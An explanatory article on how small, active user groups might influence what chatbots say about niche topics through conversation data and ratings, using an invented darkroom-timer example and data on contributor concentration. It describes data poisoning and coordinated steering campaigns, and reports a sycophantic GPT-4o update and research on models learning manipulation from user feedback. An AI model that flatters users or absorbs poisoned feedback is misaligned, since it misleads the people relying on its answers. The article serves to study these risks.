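# How small user communities can shape what AI models say about niche topics

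## How users' chats and ratings can reach a model

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, produces text using billions of numbers called weights, which its developer adjusts during training. Much of the training text comes from the public web. Developers may also use what users type to the chatbot (conversation data) and how they respond to its answers (user feedback). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists users among the company's sources of information. One person's chats have little effect on a subject that millions of people ask about. But few people write or ask about a niche topic, so the model has little other material to learn from, and a handful of very active users may supply most of what a developer collects about it. The question is whether those users can determine what the model tells everyone, either deliberately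 or simply by using the chatbot a lot.

In an invented example, eight people restore old clockwork darkroom timers and write most of the chats about them that one developer receives. All eight recommend graphite grease for the mainspring, although the few surviving repair leaflets recommend light oil. Members of the group correct the developer's chatbot when it suggests oil and give it a thumbs-up when it suggests grease. A year later, a newcomer asks the latest version what to put on the spring, and it recommends graphite grease. The eight may have caused that answer, but other things could have too, and their chats would have had to pass through many processing steps before they could affect the model.

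### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, that a model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Still, much of what the model will be able to say about darkroom timers comes from this stage. The collection can include anything the eight users have posted on a public forum, but it includes their private chats only if the developer chooses to add them.

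Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model the question-and-answer format. The developer collects requests with good responses, written by people or, increasingly, by other models, and trains the model to produce similar responses. A chat log can become such an example if a person or filter judges the chatbot's reply worth copying. Lambert explains that developers usually mask the user's side of the conversation so that the model learns to write answers, not questions. At this stage, the model would therefore learn to copy the chatbot's replies, not the eight's messages, even if they sent a thousand in praise of graphite grease. If the chatbot gives in ("you're right, use grease"), the developer might train on that reply, but the model would learn to give in after a user has insisted, which the newcomer doesn't do.

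The most obvious way for users to influence a model is through preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to give answers people rated well and less likely to give those they rated badly. In the older method, the developer first trains a second model, called a reward model, on the ratings until it can score answers roughly as people would. Then, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The ratings therefore also affect answers that nobody rated. A shorter method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

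A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer rather than comparing two, so developers need tuning methods that accept single ratings, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Developers can also use single ratings to build a reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) choose a reaction that users leave, such as a heart, train a model to predict which answers will get one, and use that prediction alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) likewise describes several reward signals whose relative weights shape the result. The developer sets those weights, and if users' approval gets a small one, a small group of users has little influence however often they rate answers.

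Many training recipes also include reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. No program can check a claim about mainspring grease, so this training has little effect on the eight users' influence.

Lambert describes current practice as messier than this sequence. Leading models go through many rounds of training, paid professionals supply many of the ratings, and models write and grade a large part of the data, so what users send in has less influence. Some applications collect users' choices between two answers only to compare versions of a model, so those choices don't change the model's weights. Users' questions can still affect training when their opinions don't. If a developer draws training prompts from real traffic and the eight constantly ask about timers, the model gets more practice on timers.

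### Ratings, corrections and silence

User feedback is explicit when the user means it as a verdict, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or a choice between two answers shown side by side. It is implicit when the developer has to infer the verdict from what the user did next. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses five categories of implicit feedback: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, saying that it was wrong and supplying the correction, asking for something the answer left out, and praising the answer. Han and colleagues also mention behaviour, such as whether the user continues the conversation or comes back the next day.

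The eight users can influence a model far more with a written correction than with a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down shows a developer only that someone disliked something about an answer. A correction such as "No, graphite grease, oil gums up within a year" contains the claim itself, and researchers have found ways to train on it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, have a model rewrite its original answer in light of the user's objection, then treat the rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither ratings nor a reward model. They show the model the user's next message, compute which words of its original answer become more or less probable given that message, and adjust the weights to shift those probabilities in the same direction.

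Both methods avoid the masking problem. They train the model to respond to an uncorrected chat, like a newcomer's, with what it would have said after the correction.

Reactions are a poor guide in other respects. People thank a chatbot for trying even when it fails, and a developer who treats thanks as approval will train on the failure. Kongsilp (2026) examines this problem in *Learning through Discernment*, and also makes the more basic point that a reaction can't add information the user didn't have. Some reactions only express taste. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and afterwards says that it should be vegan. The request is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that everyone's pasta should be vegan. Before using feedback from the eight, a developer has to separate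 tastes, such as a preference for millimetres, from claims about springs, such as an objection to oil.

### Weights, memory and retrieval

The newcomer can't tell by looking whether "graphite grease" came from the model's weights. A change to the weights reaches every user of that version and lasts until the developer changes the weights again. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), memory in the weights is the least auditable kind because nobody can readily locate or delete a given fact.

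A chatbot's memory of a user is much simpler. The product stores notes or past chats and puts them in front of the model when that person returns. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The model's weights don't change, and the notes stay with the account. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ Business Version*, they do not transfer even to colleagues in the same workspace. This makes the eight unreliable judges of their own influence on the model. One of them may well think the chatbot has "finally learned" about grease when it only has a note that this user often brings it up.

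Retrieval means fetching web pages while answering. If the eight run the only website on darkroom timers, a chatbot with web search may quote it to the newcomer within days of publication, without any training on it. If they take the page down, the effect can disappear.

Testing a model from a fresh account with web search switched off rules out memory and retrieval, but it doesn't show that the chats shaped the answer, since the same website may have been in the pretraining data. A better test would compare two models whose training differed only in whether it included the eight users' chats and ratings. The categories also overlap over time. A page that a chatbot retrieves this year can be pretraining text next year, and OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* states that saved memories can become training data if the user's settings allow it.

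### Five links

The claim that a small community has shaped a model through its chats and ratings is really five claims, and each has to hold.

1. Contributions on the topic are concentrated. Contribution concentration is the share of a body of material that comes from its most active contributors, and a power user is someone whose activity is many times that of the typical user. The share that counts is the share within the topic. A developer's chats as a whole may come from a vast and varied public while the ones about darkroom timers come from eight people.

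2. Little other material competes with them. The leaflets compete, and so do old forum threads. So, probably, does everything in the model's training about clocks in general, because a model with nothing on timers can still extrapolate from their neighbours. If clockmakers everywhere oil their springs, the eight are up against all of them. How small a share of the data can win such a contest is a matter of arithmetic and experiment.

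3. The pipeline weights items and not people. In ordinary preference tuning every comparison counts once, so a person who supplies two hundred counts two hundred times. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, divide each rater's influence by the number of comparisons that rater made, for a result they call "one person, one voice", but that is a correction they add to the usual objective. A per-user cap, which limits how many items from one person enter the training data, is a blunter tool for the same job. Neither helps much if the eight are the only people talking about timers. Eight voices out of eight is still all of them.

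4. Training carries the effect to other users' questions. The newcomer will use different words and won't mention grease. A thumbs-up applies to a whole answer, and the model may pick up its brisk tone or its length and leave the lubricant behind; Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style. Or the developer may want the effect to stay put. Jin and colleagues tie their training to a summary of each user's preferences, so that the model can serve one person's habits without imposing them on the rest.

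5. Safeguards miss it. Developers filter training data and test models before release. But a sentence about spring lubricant is polite and harmless, it reads well, and few test sets are likely to contain a question about it. A human reviewer would have to know about timers, and the people who know about timers are the eight.

If any one of these links fails, the eight can't influence the model by this route. A website that the chatbot retrieves while answering bypasses the third and fourth links entirely, which is one reason to treat retrieval separately. The links tend to hold or fail together. For example, when few other people know the subject, the eight have no competitors and the developer has no one to check them. It would therefore be wrong to guess a probability for each link and multiply them as if they were independent. Strong evidence for one link, such as a few people writing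 most of the chats on a subject, also doesn't show that the chats changed a model.

### Attackers, partisans and experts

The five links work the same way whatever the eight users want and whether or not they are right about grease, but a developer deciding what to do about these users has to consider both their aims and their accuracy.

If the eight accounts really belong to one person who sells graphite grease, this is an attack. Security researchers call it data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change what the trained model does. Williams and colleagues distinguish such malicious steering from honest reasons for bad feedback, such as liking to hear one's own opinion repeated or approving of advice before its consequences are known.

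Partisans are users who promote a claim they believe. For example, darkroom-timer enthusiasts may have argued about grease and oil for thirty years, with the grease side using chatbots more. Those users may never discuss it among themselves, or they may agree on a forum to correct the chatbot whenever it says oil. The organised version is a form of algorithmic collective action, which Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) define in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* as users coordinating changes to shared data to steer a model. Poisoning research mostly studies how to craft the best attack, whereas *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) examines who is acting and how that affects their aims and success. A partisan campaign can use the same techniques as an attack. It differs mainly in that its members would defend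 the claim openly, and this distinction becomes less clear if they hide their coordination.

Sincere experts are a difficult case for safeguards. Suppose the eight have opened hundreds of timers, found the oiled springs gummed solid, and concluded that the leaflets are wrong. They may be the only people alive who know this. A developer should want this kind of influence from user feedback, but a safeguard may well remove it and make the model worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues find that a model acting as judge often fails to prefer the corrected answer when a model could not have made the correction without the user. A filter built on such a judge would be weakest on the knowledge that only the experts have.

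All eight could be sincere and still be wrong. If they learned the grease trick from the same mistaken book, their agreement should count as only one opinion, and Kongsilp's point about reactions applies to them too. A grease seller with eight accounts, a faction and a circle of real experts can all leave the same corrections and ratings in the log. To treat them differently, a developer has to find out from other sources whether the accounts belong to separate people, who makes money from grease, and whether anyone with a working timer disagrees.

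## What developers disclose about training on user data

The eight timer restorers can influence a model through their chats only if its developer keeps those chats and trains on them. Companies state in their published terms how they may use chats, and a few other documents describe part of the process.

### What the policies permit

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the terms of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to narrower policies and FAQs. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected the policies linked from its sign-up screens, interface and settings. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using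 categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. A second team member reviewed each person's coding.

The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The uncertainty is mostly about Amazon, whose privacy policies don't mention AI training. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in its chatbot that the company may review and keep users' interactions to develop its services, "including AI models", but their table of practices lists Amazon as "Not Specified". The other five companies give themselves written permission to train on chats, though often with a "may" or a "could".

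Privacy policies can also leave out things that companies do, so an omission is weak evidence that a company doesn't do something. King and colleagues found that only Anthropic and Google named user feedback as a source of training data, and they marked OpenAI "Not Specified". Yet in a blog post on 2 May 2025, OpenAI explained that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

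King and colleagues quote Microsoft telling users that it trains on real chats because more varied conversations help its models understand "regional languages, geographies, cultural references, and trending topics". If so, users' chats may help most on niche topics such as darkroom timers. But Microsoft wrote this to persuade people to share their data, and it isn't a measurement of how much their chats help.

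### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic used to be the exception among the six developers. In an older version of its *Privacy Policy*, it promised not to train on chats unless its systems had flagged them for safety review, the user had reported them (for instance by rating an answer), or the user had opted in. Under those terms the eight, like everyone else, could have contributed only by taking a deliberate step, which probably made contributors keener and less typical than Claude's users as a whole.

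Anthropic announced a new policy on training with user data in August 2025. The policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of the coding assistant Claude Code through those plans, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. Existing users had to choose whether to allow training, and after the deadline they couldn't continue using Claude until they had chosen. Anthropic first planned to apply the policy from 28 September but moved the date to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The change applies to new chats and to old ones that a user resumes.

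Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classifies it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, as do King and colleagues. The policy's wording supports them. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that permits training "unless you opt out through your account settings". Still, every user has to make this choice, whereas most would never see a buried setting. King and colleagues point out that most people leave defaults alone, so Anthropic's screen may have led more people to refuse than a buried setting would have, though the announcement gives no figures.

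The same announcement extended retention from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. The longer period matters more for rare subjects. A developer can collect plenty of chats about cooking in a month, but chats about darkroom timers may take years to accumulate. Users can still withdraw a chat from future training by deleting it.

### The terms in late 2026

Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026). *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok and Meta AI as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses.

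OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish enough detail for a closer comparison. OpenAI explains its rules in *How your data is used to improve model performance* and in its *US privacy policy*, which it updated in May 2026. Anthropic has two help pages titled *Is my data used for model training?*, one for consumers and one for business customers. It revised its privacy policy again, effective 10 September 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* still lists an opt-out from training in the account settings. Google explains its rules in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying questions and answers. Google revised its pages in October. The anoni.net community (2026) checked them again on 8 November and reported in *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* that training was still on by default for adults.

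| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Training unless the user opts out | Training unless the user opts out | Training while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Business customers | No training unless the organisation opts in | No training by default, except on chats that someone rates or reports | No training without the customer's permission |
| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Five years with training allowed, 30 days without | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that people review |
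| De-identification | Reduces personal information before training | Filters or obscures sensitive data; separates ratings from the user's ID | Disconnects chats from the account before outside reviewers see them |
| Ratings | Whole conversation may enter training, even after an opt-out | Whole conversation may enter training, even after an opt-out | With the setting off, feedback also submits the last 24 hours of chats |

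OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, which it may do when the user allows training. If one of the eight discovered that graphite grease ruins mainsprings and deleted a year of chats recommending it, any de-identified copies could remain, and so could whatever a model had learned from them.

King and colleagues give more detail on Microsoft and Meta, as of May 2025. Microsoft let users opt out, excluded signed-in users under 18 and the contents of uploaded files, and said it would remove names, addresses and other identifiers before training. Meta had no clear opt-out from training on chats and no fixed limit on how long it kept them. It also trained on what people shared on its other products, including posts and photo captions but not private messages. If the eight run a Facebook group, Meta may be able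 to use their posts as well as their chats.

*Google to stop blocking search history* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 Google told users it would also begin training models on their search history and on data from services such as Maps, Translate and Google News. People who refused lost their saved search history. On 30 November Google announced a separate setting that will let them keep it, to be introduced over the following months. School and university accounts are exempt, according to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*. Search data could bring in many people who have never discussed timers with a chatbot. But a search such as "timer mainspring oil or grease" mostly shows what someone wants to know, so it adds little that could compete with the eight's answer.

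The exemptions for business customers may strengthen a small group's position. When a museum conservator who repairs timers asks a chatbot about them through an employer's account, the conversation is normally not used for training, while a hobbyist's conversation on a personal account is. King and colleagues criticise this two-tier system because it gives businesses more privacy than consumers. On a specialised subject, it could also exclude from the training data many of the professionals who might have disagreed with the hobbyists. Some business data is becoming even less accessible to developers. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that since November 2026, enterprise customers using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models have been able to keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

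### What happens to a rating

When a user clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT or Claude, OpenAI or Anthropic may use the entire conversation for training. Anthropic also stores any custom style or preferences the user had set. If one of the eight argues with the chatbot about oil for twenty minutes and then gives its final answer a thumbs-up, the developer receives the whole argument, including the claim about grease and the reasons for it.

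Rating a chat can make it available for training even if the user has opted out. The version of OpenAI's page dated 13 March 2026 does not mention this exception, but the later help-centre version explains it. For business accounts, Anthropic may train on rated chats unless the account's owner has disabled the rating buttons, whereas OpenAI requires an organisation that uses its API to switch on feedback sharing first. Because opt-outs and exemptions remove users' chats from the training pool and ratings can return some of them, rated conversations come from an even more self-selected group than conversations in general.

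OpenAI's May 2025 blog post describes in unusual detail how the company uses user ratings. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. For an update in April 2025, it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI believes the new signal, combined with other changes, had weakened its main reward signal.

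So ordinary users' ratings entered the training of a released model. But OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each signal had, or whether someone who rates a thousand answers counts a thousand times. The episode also concerned the model's general manner, which ratings on any subject could affect, so it isn't an example of a few people changing what a model says about one topic.

The combination of signals could still matter on a niche topic, even if users' approval has a small weight. Suppose, as a simplification, that the developer adds the signals together:

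total score = *a* × correctness + *b* × helpfulness + *c* × safety + *d* × user approval

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the weights. On a well-known subject, the correctness signal can give a wrong answer a low score and outweigh users' approval of it. But if the system that judges correctness has no information about timers, it may give "use oil" and "use grease" the same score. Both answers are also equally safe and about equally helpful, so the first three terms cancel and the total scores differ by *d* times the difference in user approval. Training would favour grease however small *d* was, although a very small difference might have no noticeable effect. This assumes that the approval signal reflects the eight's view of grease and not just their taste in style.

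OpenAI also uses ratings without training on them. Before releasing an update, it gives the new model to a small number of users and compares overall figures, such as the proportion of thumbs-up ratings, with the old model's. The eight have almost no influence here, since they are unlikely to be in the test and their ratings would be far outnumbered by ratings on other subjects. After the April episode, OpenAI planned to add, in some cases, a test phase in which volunteers give direct feedback. A determined community could join this phase more easily, although volunteers' comments might affect only the decision to release a model.

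Google has human reviewers assess whether answers in a subset of chats are poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones, which it uses to improve its models. A reviewer who gets a chat from one of the eight users may have to look up the lubricant. If the main source on the web is the group's own site, the reviewer could end up endorsing the group's view, though a reviewer who finds a scanned repair leaflet might favour oil instead.

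### How often models learn from use

The delay between a correction and a new model affects how well a group can deliberately steer the chatbot's answers. With quick retraining, the eight could correct the chatbot, check the next version and try something else if the answer hadn't changed. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it a year earlier, and that each involved new post-training (the stages after pretraining). A persistent group would have had roughly five attempts that year, if its chats had entered the training data in time for each update.

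User feedback can affect a product much sooner than that. OpenAI finished releasing the April update on a Friday, watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It was responding to a general problem with the model, and a complaint about spring lubricant would hardly have led it to do the same. Restoring an old version also requires no training.

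Small communities are likely to matter for coding assistants, because many programming libraries have only a few serious users. OpenAI may train on what individuals type into Codex, its coding assistant, unless they opt out, and it has a separate control for training on the full environments in which Codex works. Anthropic treats coding sessions from consumer accounts the same way as chats. If six people maintain an obscure library and correct the assistant whenever it uses an outdated command, they could supply most of the conversation data about that library. Neither company's terms include a schedule for retraining on these sessions. Developers can often run the code, though, so a wrong correction is more likely to fail a test before it reaches anyone else.

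### What no developer's documents state

All these terms are permissions. A company that writes that it "may" train on a chat keeps the right to do so, but the chat could remain in storage unused until someone deletes it. Even if one of the eight proved that a developer was allowed to train on a particular chat, that wouldn't show that the developer did so or that the chat changed any answer. King and colleagues add that isolating the effect of any single piece of training data is practically impossible.

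No document from these companies explains how they choose chats from those they are allowed to use, and the method could greatly change how many of a small community's chats are used for training. In a hypothetical case, a developer holds a billion eligible chats, of which 2,000 are about darkroom timers, all from the eight. If it picks a million chats at random, it should expect about two timer chats. If it instead takes up to 500 chats on each subject, to cover a wide range, it gets 500 timer chats, 250 times as many. Google also doesn't give the proportion of chats that go to human review, saying only that it is "a subset".

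None of them mentions a per-user cap either. Developers may well have one, since people who run large online services have reason to limit the influence of spammers and automated accounts. OpenAI describes removing duplicates and spam from its training data, which would help if eight people pasted in the same sentence, but less if they spent years making the same claim in their own words.

Privacy protections could make such a cap harder to apply. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine it with that person's other conversations. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. Someone who then sees forty chats recommending graphite grease can't tell whether they came from forty people or one. A developer could solve this by applying the cap before removing identities, or by replacing each account with a random code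 used only for counting. The companies' documents describe neither method, and King and colleagues found the policies unclear on whether or when developers unlink chats from users' identities.

The weight of user data on rare subjects is just as unclear. OpenAI says it uses synthetic data, which is training material generated by models, partly to supplement areas "where data is sparse or imbalanced". Darkroom timers are such an area, though OpenAI doesn't list the subjects it supplements. The effect would depend on what the generating model started from. If it relied on the old repair leaflets, it could produce thousands of examples recommending oil, which would far outnumber the eight's chats about grease. If it started from those chats, it could turn a few dozen conversations into thousands, and a cap on the original chats would not limit the copies.

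## How concentrated chat and feedback data are

Developers don't publish how many people produced the chats they train on, so outsiders can count contributors only in datasets that are open to inspection or that users have donated.

WildChat is the most informative of these. To collect it, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research group, put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models and data. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice to the collection and publication of their chats. The first release covers April 2023 to May 2024 and holds more than a million conversations, about half of them in English. Other researchers have since used WildChat to fine-tune models.

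### Fiction in WildChat

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) searched WildChat's 573,453 English conversations for requests for fiction. Their first search, for the words "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene", found 200,334 conversations. But "script" also matches programming questions, and many people ask for a story without using any of the four words. So the researchers used a word list to exclude probable non-fiction, then used o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to classify whether the user was asking for fiction in each remaining conversation. The model was given the conversation's first three exchanges, a definition of fiction and one worked example.

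The model labelled 195,271 conversations, or 34%, as fiction. The keyword search had given almost the same total, but the two sets overlapped by only about half. To check the model, all three researchers labelled 300 random conversations by hand. Their consensus matched 97% of the model's fiction labels, and the model found 94% of the conversations they had agreed were fiction.

Counting people was harder because WildChat identifies visitors only by a hashed IP address, an internet address scrambled so that nobody can read the original. Someone who chats at home and in a library appears as two visitors. Gupta and colleagues therefore merged addresses from the same state or region that had sent nearly identical prompts of more than 30 characters, which reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users.

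Two percent of the users in the fiction subset produced more than 80% of its conversations. If the 10,082 figure refers to users who asked for fiction, about 200 people averaged more than 770 conversations each, while the rest averaged about four. Counting only one conversation per user reduced fiction's share of the English data from 34% to 7.1%. Training on every conversation would therefore give fiction nearly five times as much weight as training on one conversation per user.

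The user estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may merge strangers who paste the same popular template, or everyone behind a university's shared address, into one heavy user. A person whose address changes every week and who never repeats a prompt would be counted as many light users. However, each of the individual histories that Gupta and colleagues read looks like the work of one person. The most prolific user started nearly the same fan story, set in the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, thousands of times over several months. Another held more than 900 conversations, over 200 of which mentioned the actor Matthew Broderick.

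These two users are the closest match in WildChat to the eight timer restorers. If a model were trained on this data, most of its chats about each story would probably come from one person. But a story makes no claim that could mislead a newcomer, and repetitive chats are easy to remove. Among the ten most prolific users, 85% of the prompts were repeats or near-repeats, compared with 42% for the average user with at least two fiction conversations. A developer that removes near-duplicates would lose most of what those ten users wrote but would keep the restorers' advice, because it is reworded.

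### Whether ordinary chatbots look like this

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used Microsoft's logs to study people who began using Bing Copilot, the company's mainstream chatbot, between April and September 2024. The logs identify users by account logins and cookies, which are much more reliable than IP addresses. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, but a small group used it on far more, so the distribution of days used was heavy-tailed.

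Copilot also has power users, but the study can't show what share of the conversations they produce because its sample over-represents heavy users by design. To get enough people at every level of activity, the researchers sampled about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 with 50 or more. The sample included 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations.

Heavy users also talked about different things. Creative writing made up 3.5% of conversations among people active on ten days or fewer, and 6.4% among those active on 26 days or more. Programming was also more common among the heavier users (8.9% versus 5.1%), while travel was less common (1.2% versus 3.2%). A developer that samples conversations at random will therefore get more of the subjects heavy users like than one that samples people. Individuals mostly kept to their habits, and over time they covered 10–30%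 fewer kinds of task and subject.

WildChat's users resembled Copilot's heavy users more than its light ones. Even the least active WildChat users devoted 21.6% of their conversations to creative writing and 14.5% to programming. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the mix of subjects using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. WildChat's divergence was 0.28 from Copilot's light users and 0.19 from its heavy users. They concluded that WildChat is skewed towards power users, probably because it was hosted on Hugging Face. Gupta and colleagues suggest it also attracted unusual visitors because it was free, needed no login and lacked the usual limits on each person's use.

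The skew remained even though Hicke and Tomlinson had already removed the busiest addresses. To exclude shared networks, they dropped every address with more than 161 conversations, along with any that appeared under more than three countries, states or languages. This removed less than 0.2% of addresses (3,099) but about 21% of conversations (677,000). The same filter would probably have removed most of the 200 fiction enthusiasts from the first release.

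Some of WildChat's heaviest users may not be people. The larger release that Hicke and Tomlinson used, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Its later months contain huge bursts of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation, which suggests that programs sent them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, counted 2,641,054 users and 4,743,336 conversations in this release. Nearly 95% of the users had a single conversation, and only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. A random sample of 300 of them averaged 418 conversations each, so these 837 users, 0.03% of the total, probably supplied about 350,000 conversations, or 7% of the release.

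The same table gives a mean of 1.8 conversations per user and a standard deviation of 247.9. A few enormous contributors must be responsible for so wide a spread. The largest number in a list can't be smaller than the sum of the squares divided by the sum, which here gives

largest user ≥ (247.9² + 1.8²) / 1.8 ≈ 34,000 conversations

One address therefore sent at least 34,000 conversations, so it more likely belonged to a script or a shared connection than to one person. If a developer's filters missed such a script, its conversations would count in training like any other contributor's.

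Donated chat histories are much less lopsided. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which totaled 202,590 conversations. The mean was 161.8 conversations per person and the median was 60. The 530 people with at least 30 conversations spread over at least a year were 42% of the donors and supplied 78% of the conversations, whereas 2% of users supplied a similar share of WildChat's fiction.

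These figures come from whole accounts, so changing IP addresses can't distort them. But the donors were active ChatGPT users recruited through a website for paid online tasks. People who tried ChatGPT once and left are missing, and including them would make the distribution look more uneven. Karnam and colleagues also collected histories from 300 people but required at least 100 conversations from each, so their collection has no light users. ChatGPT's real distribution probably lies somewhere between the donated histories and WildChat, so we can't assume that 2% of its users write 80% of its chats on any subject.

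### Data that people wrote or rated for training

Contributions to volunteer projects have been similarly uneven. OpenAssistant was an early attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT's training data. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, wrote the assistant's replies and ranked each other's work. Their chart shows that a few power users supplied "a significant proportion" of the dataset, though they give no percentage. They expected these users' values and interests to be over-represented, and they suspected that some volunteers had used automated tools. They also trained models on the data and released them, so the heavy contributors' writing reached finished models.

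A points system with daily, weekly and all-time leaderboards rewarded people for contributing more. Spanish became the second main language of the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues attribute this to prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community who had promoted the project. A well-connected member of a small community could likewise change the make-up of an open dataset by promoting it, without writing much of it.

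Aya, a later volunteer project, collected 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. According to *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), the median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied everything, and Zulu and Sindhi each had only one contributor.

Aya also shows how concentration weakens quality control. The project relied on speakers of each language to edit and rate one another's entries. In Zulu and Sindhi, the person who wrote the original entries also made all the edits, so no second speaker corrected their mistakes. One contributor made 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Standard Arabic that contained no questions or instructions, only extracts from texts as prompts and their continuations as answers. A formatting fault repeated across thousands of entries is easy to spot, unlike a wrong belief about mainspring grease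 in well-formed ones.

Paid projects can keep individual shares small. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a set of preference ratings from 3,603 hired annotators in five countries. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, and the busiest completed 249. Since at least half completed 26 or more, the total is at least 46,800, and the busiest annotator supplied at most about half a percent of the conversations. One annotator's share of the conversations on a niche topic could still be far higher.

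Public voting sites usually give only totals, which reveal less about how concentrated the votes are. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three votes each. That average is consistent with most users voting two or three times, but also with 89,000 people voting once and 1,000 voting 151 times.

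The French government runs a similar site and publishes its conversations, votes and users' reactions to individual messages, as *compar:IA* (2026) describes. A newer release contains about 208,000 reactions. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses this release using only the last decisive vote in each conversation, which leaves 137,293 votes from conversations in French. This rule limits each conversation to one vote, but without a limit per person, someone can still be counted fifty times across fifty conversations.

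### Who presses the rating buttons

Far fewer people rate answers than read them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. They picked 372 developers at random from those who had made more than ten requests. These developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The ratings fell in about 120 conversations, 2% of the total, so at most about 120 of the developers, under a third, rated anything.

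The rate was higher for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the US public in 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that 31% of its users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings appeared in 19% of conversations but on fewer than 5% of the chatbot's messages. Many users had presumably come to try out a new chatbot, so they may have been more willing to rate it than developers in the middle of a task. Their judgements were also unreliable. When Meta showed paid reviewers messages that users had flagged as nonsensical, the reviewers called 53% of them good. Meta still used both the ratings and the reviewers' labels to train the next version.

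People report rating much more often than the logs suggest. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 people about the thumbs buttons in ChatGPT. Of the roughly 400 who said how often they had used the buttons, 53% said they had done so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. Part of the gap arises because the survey counted a long session the same way whether it included one click or many. People may also misremember how often they clicked. The logs are therefore a better guide to how many ratings a developer receives.

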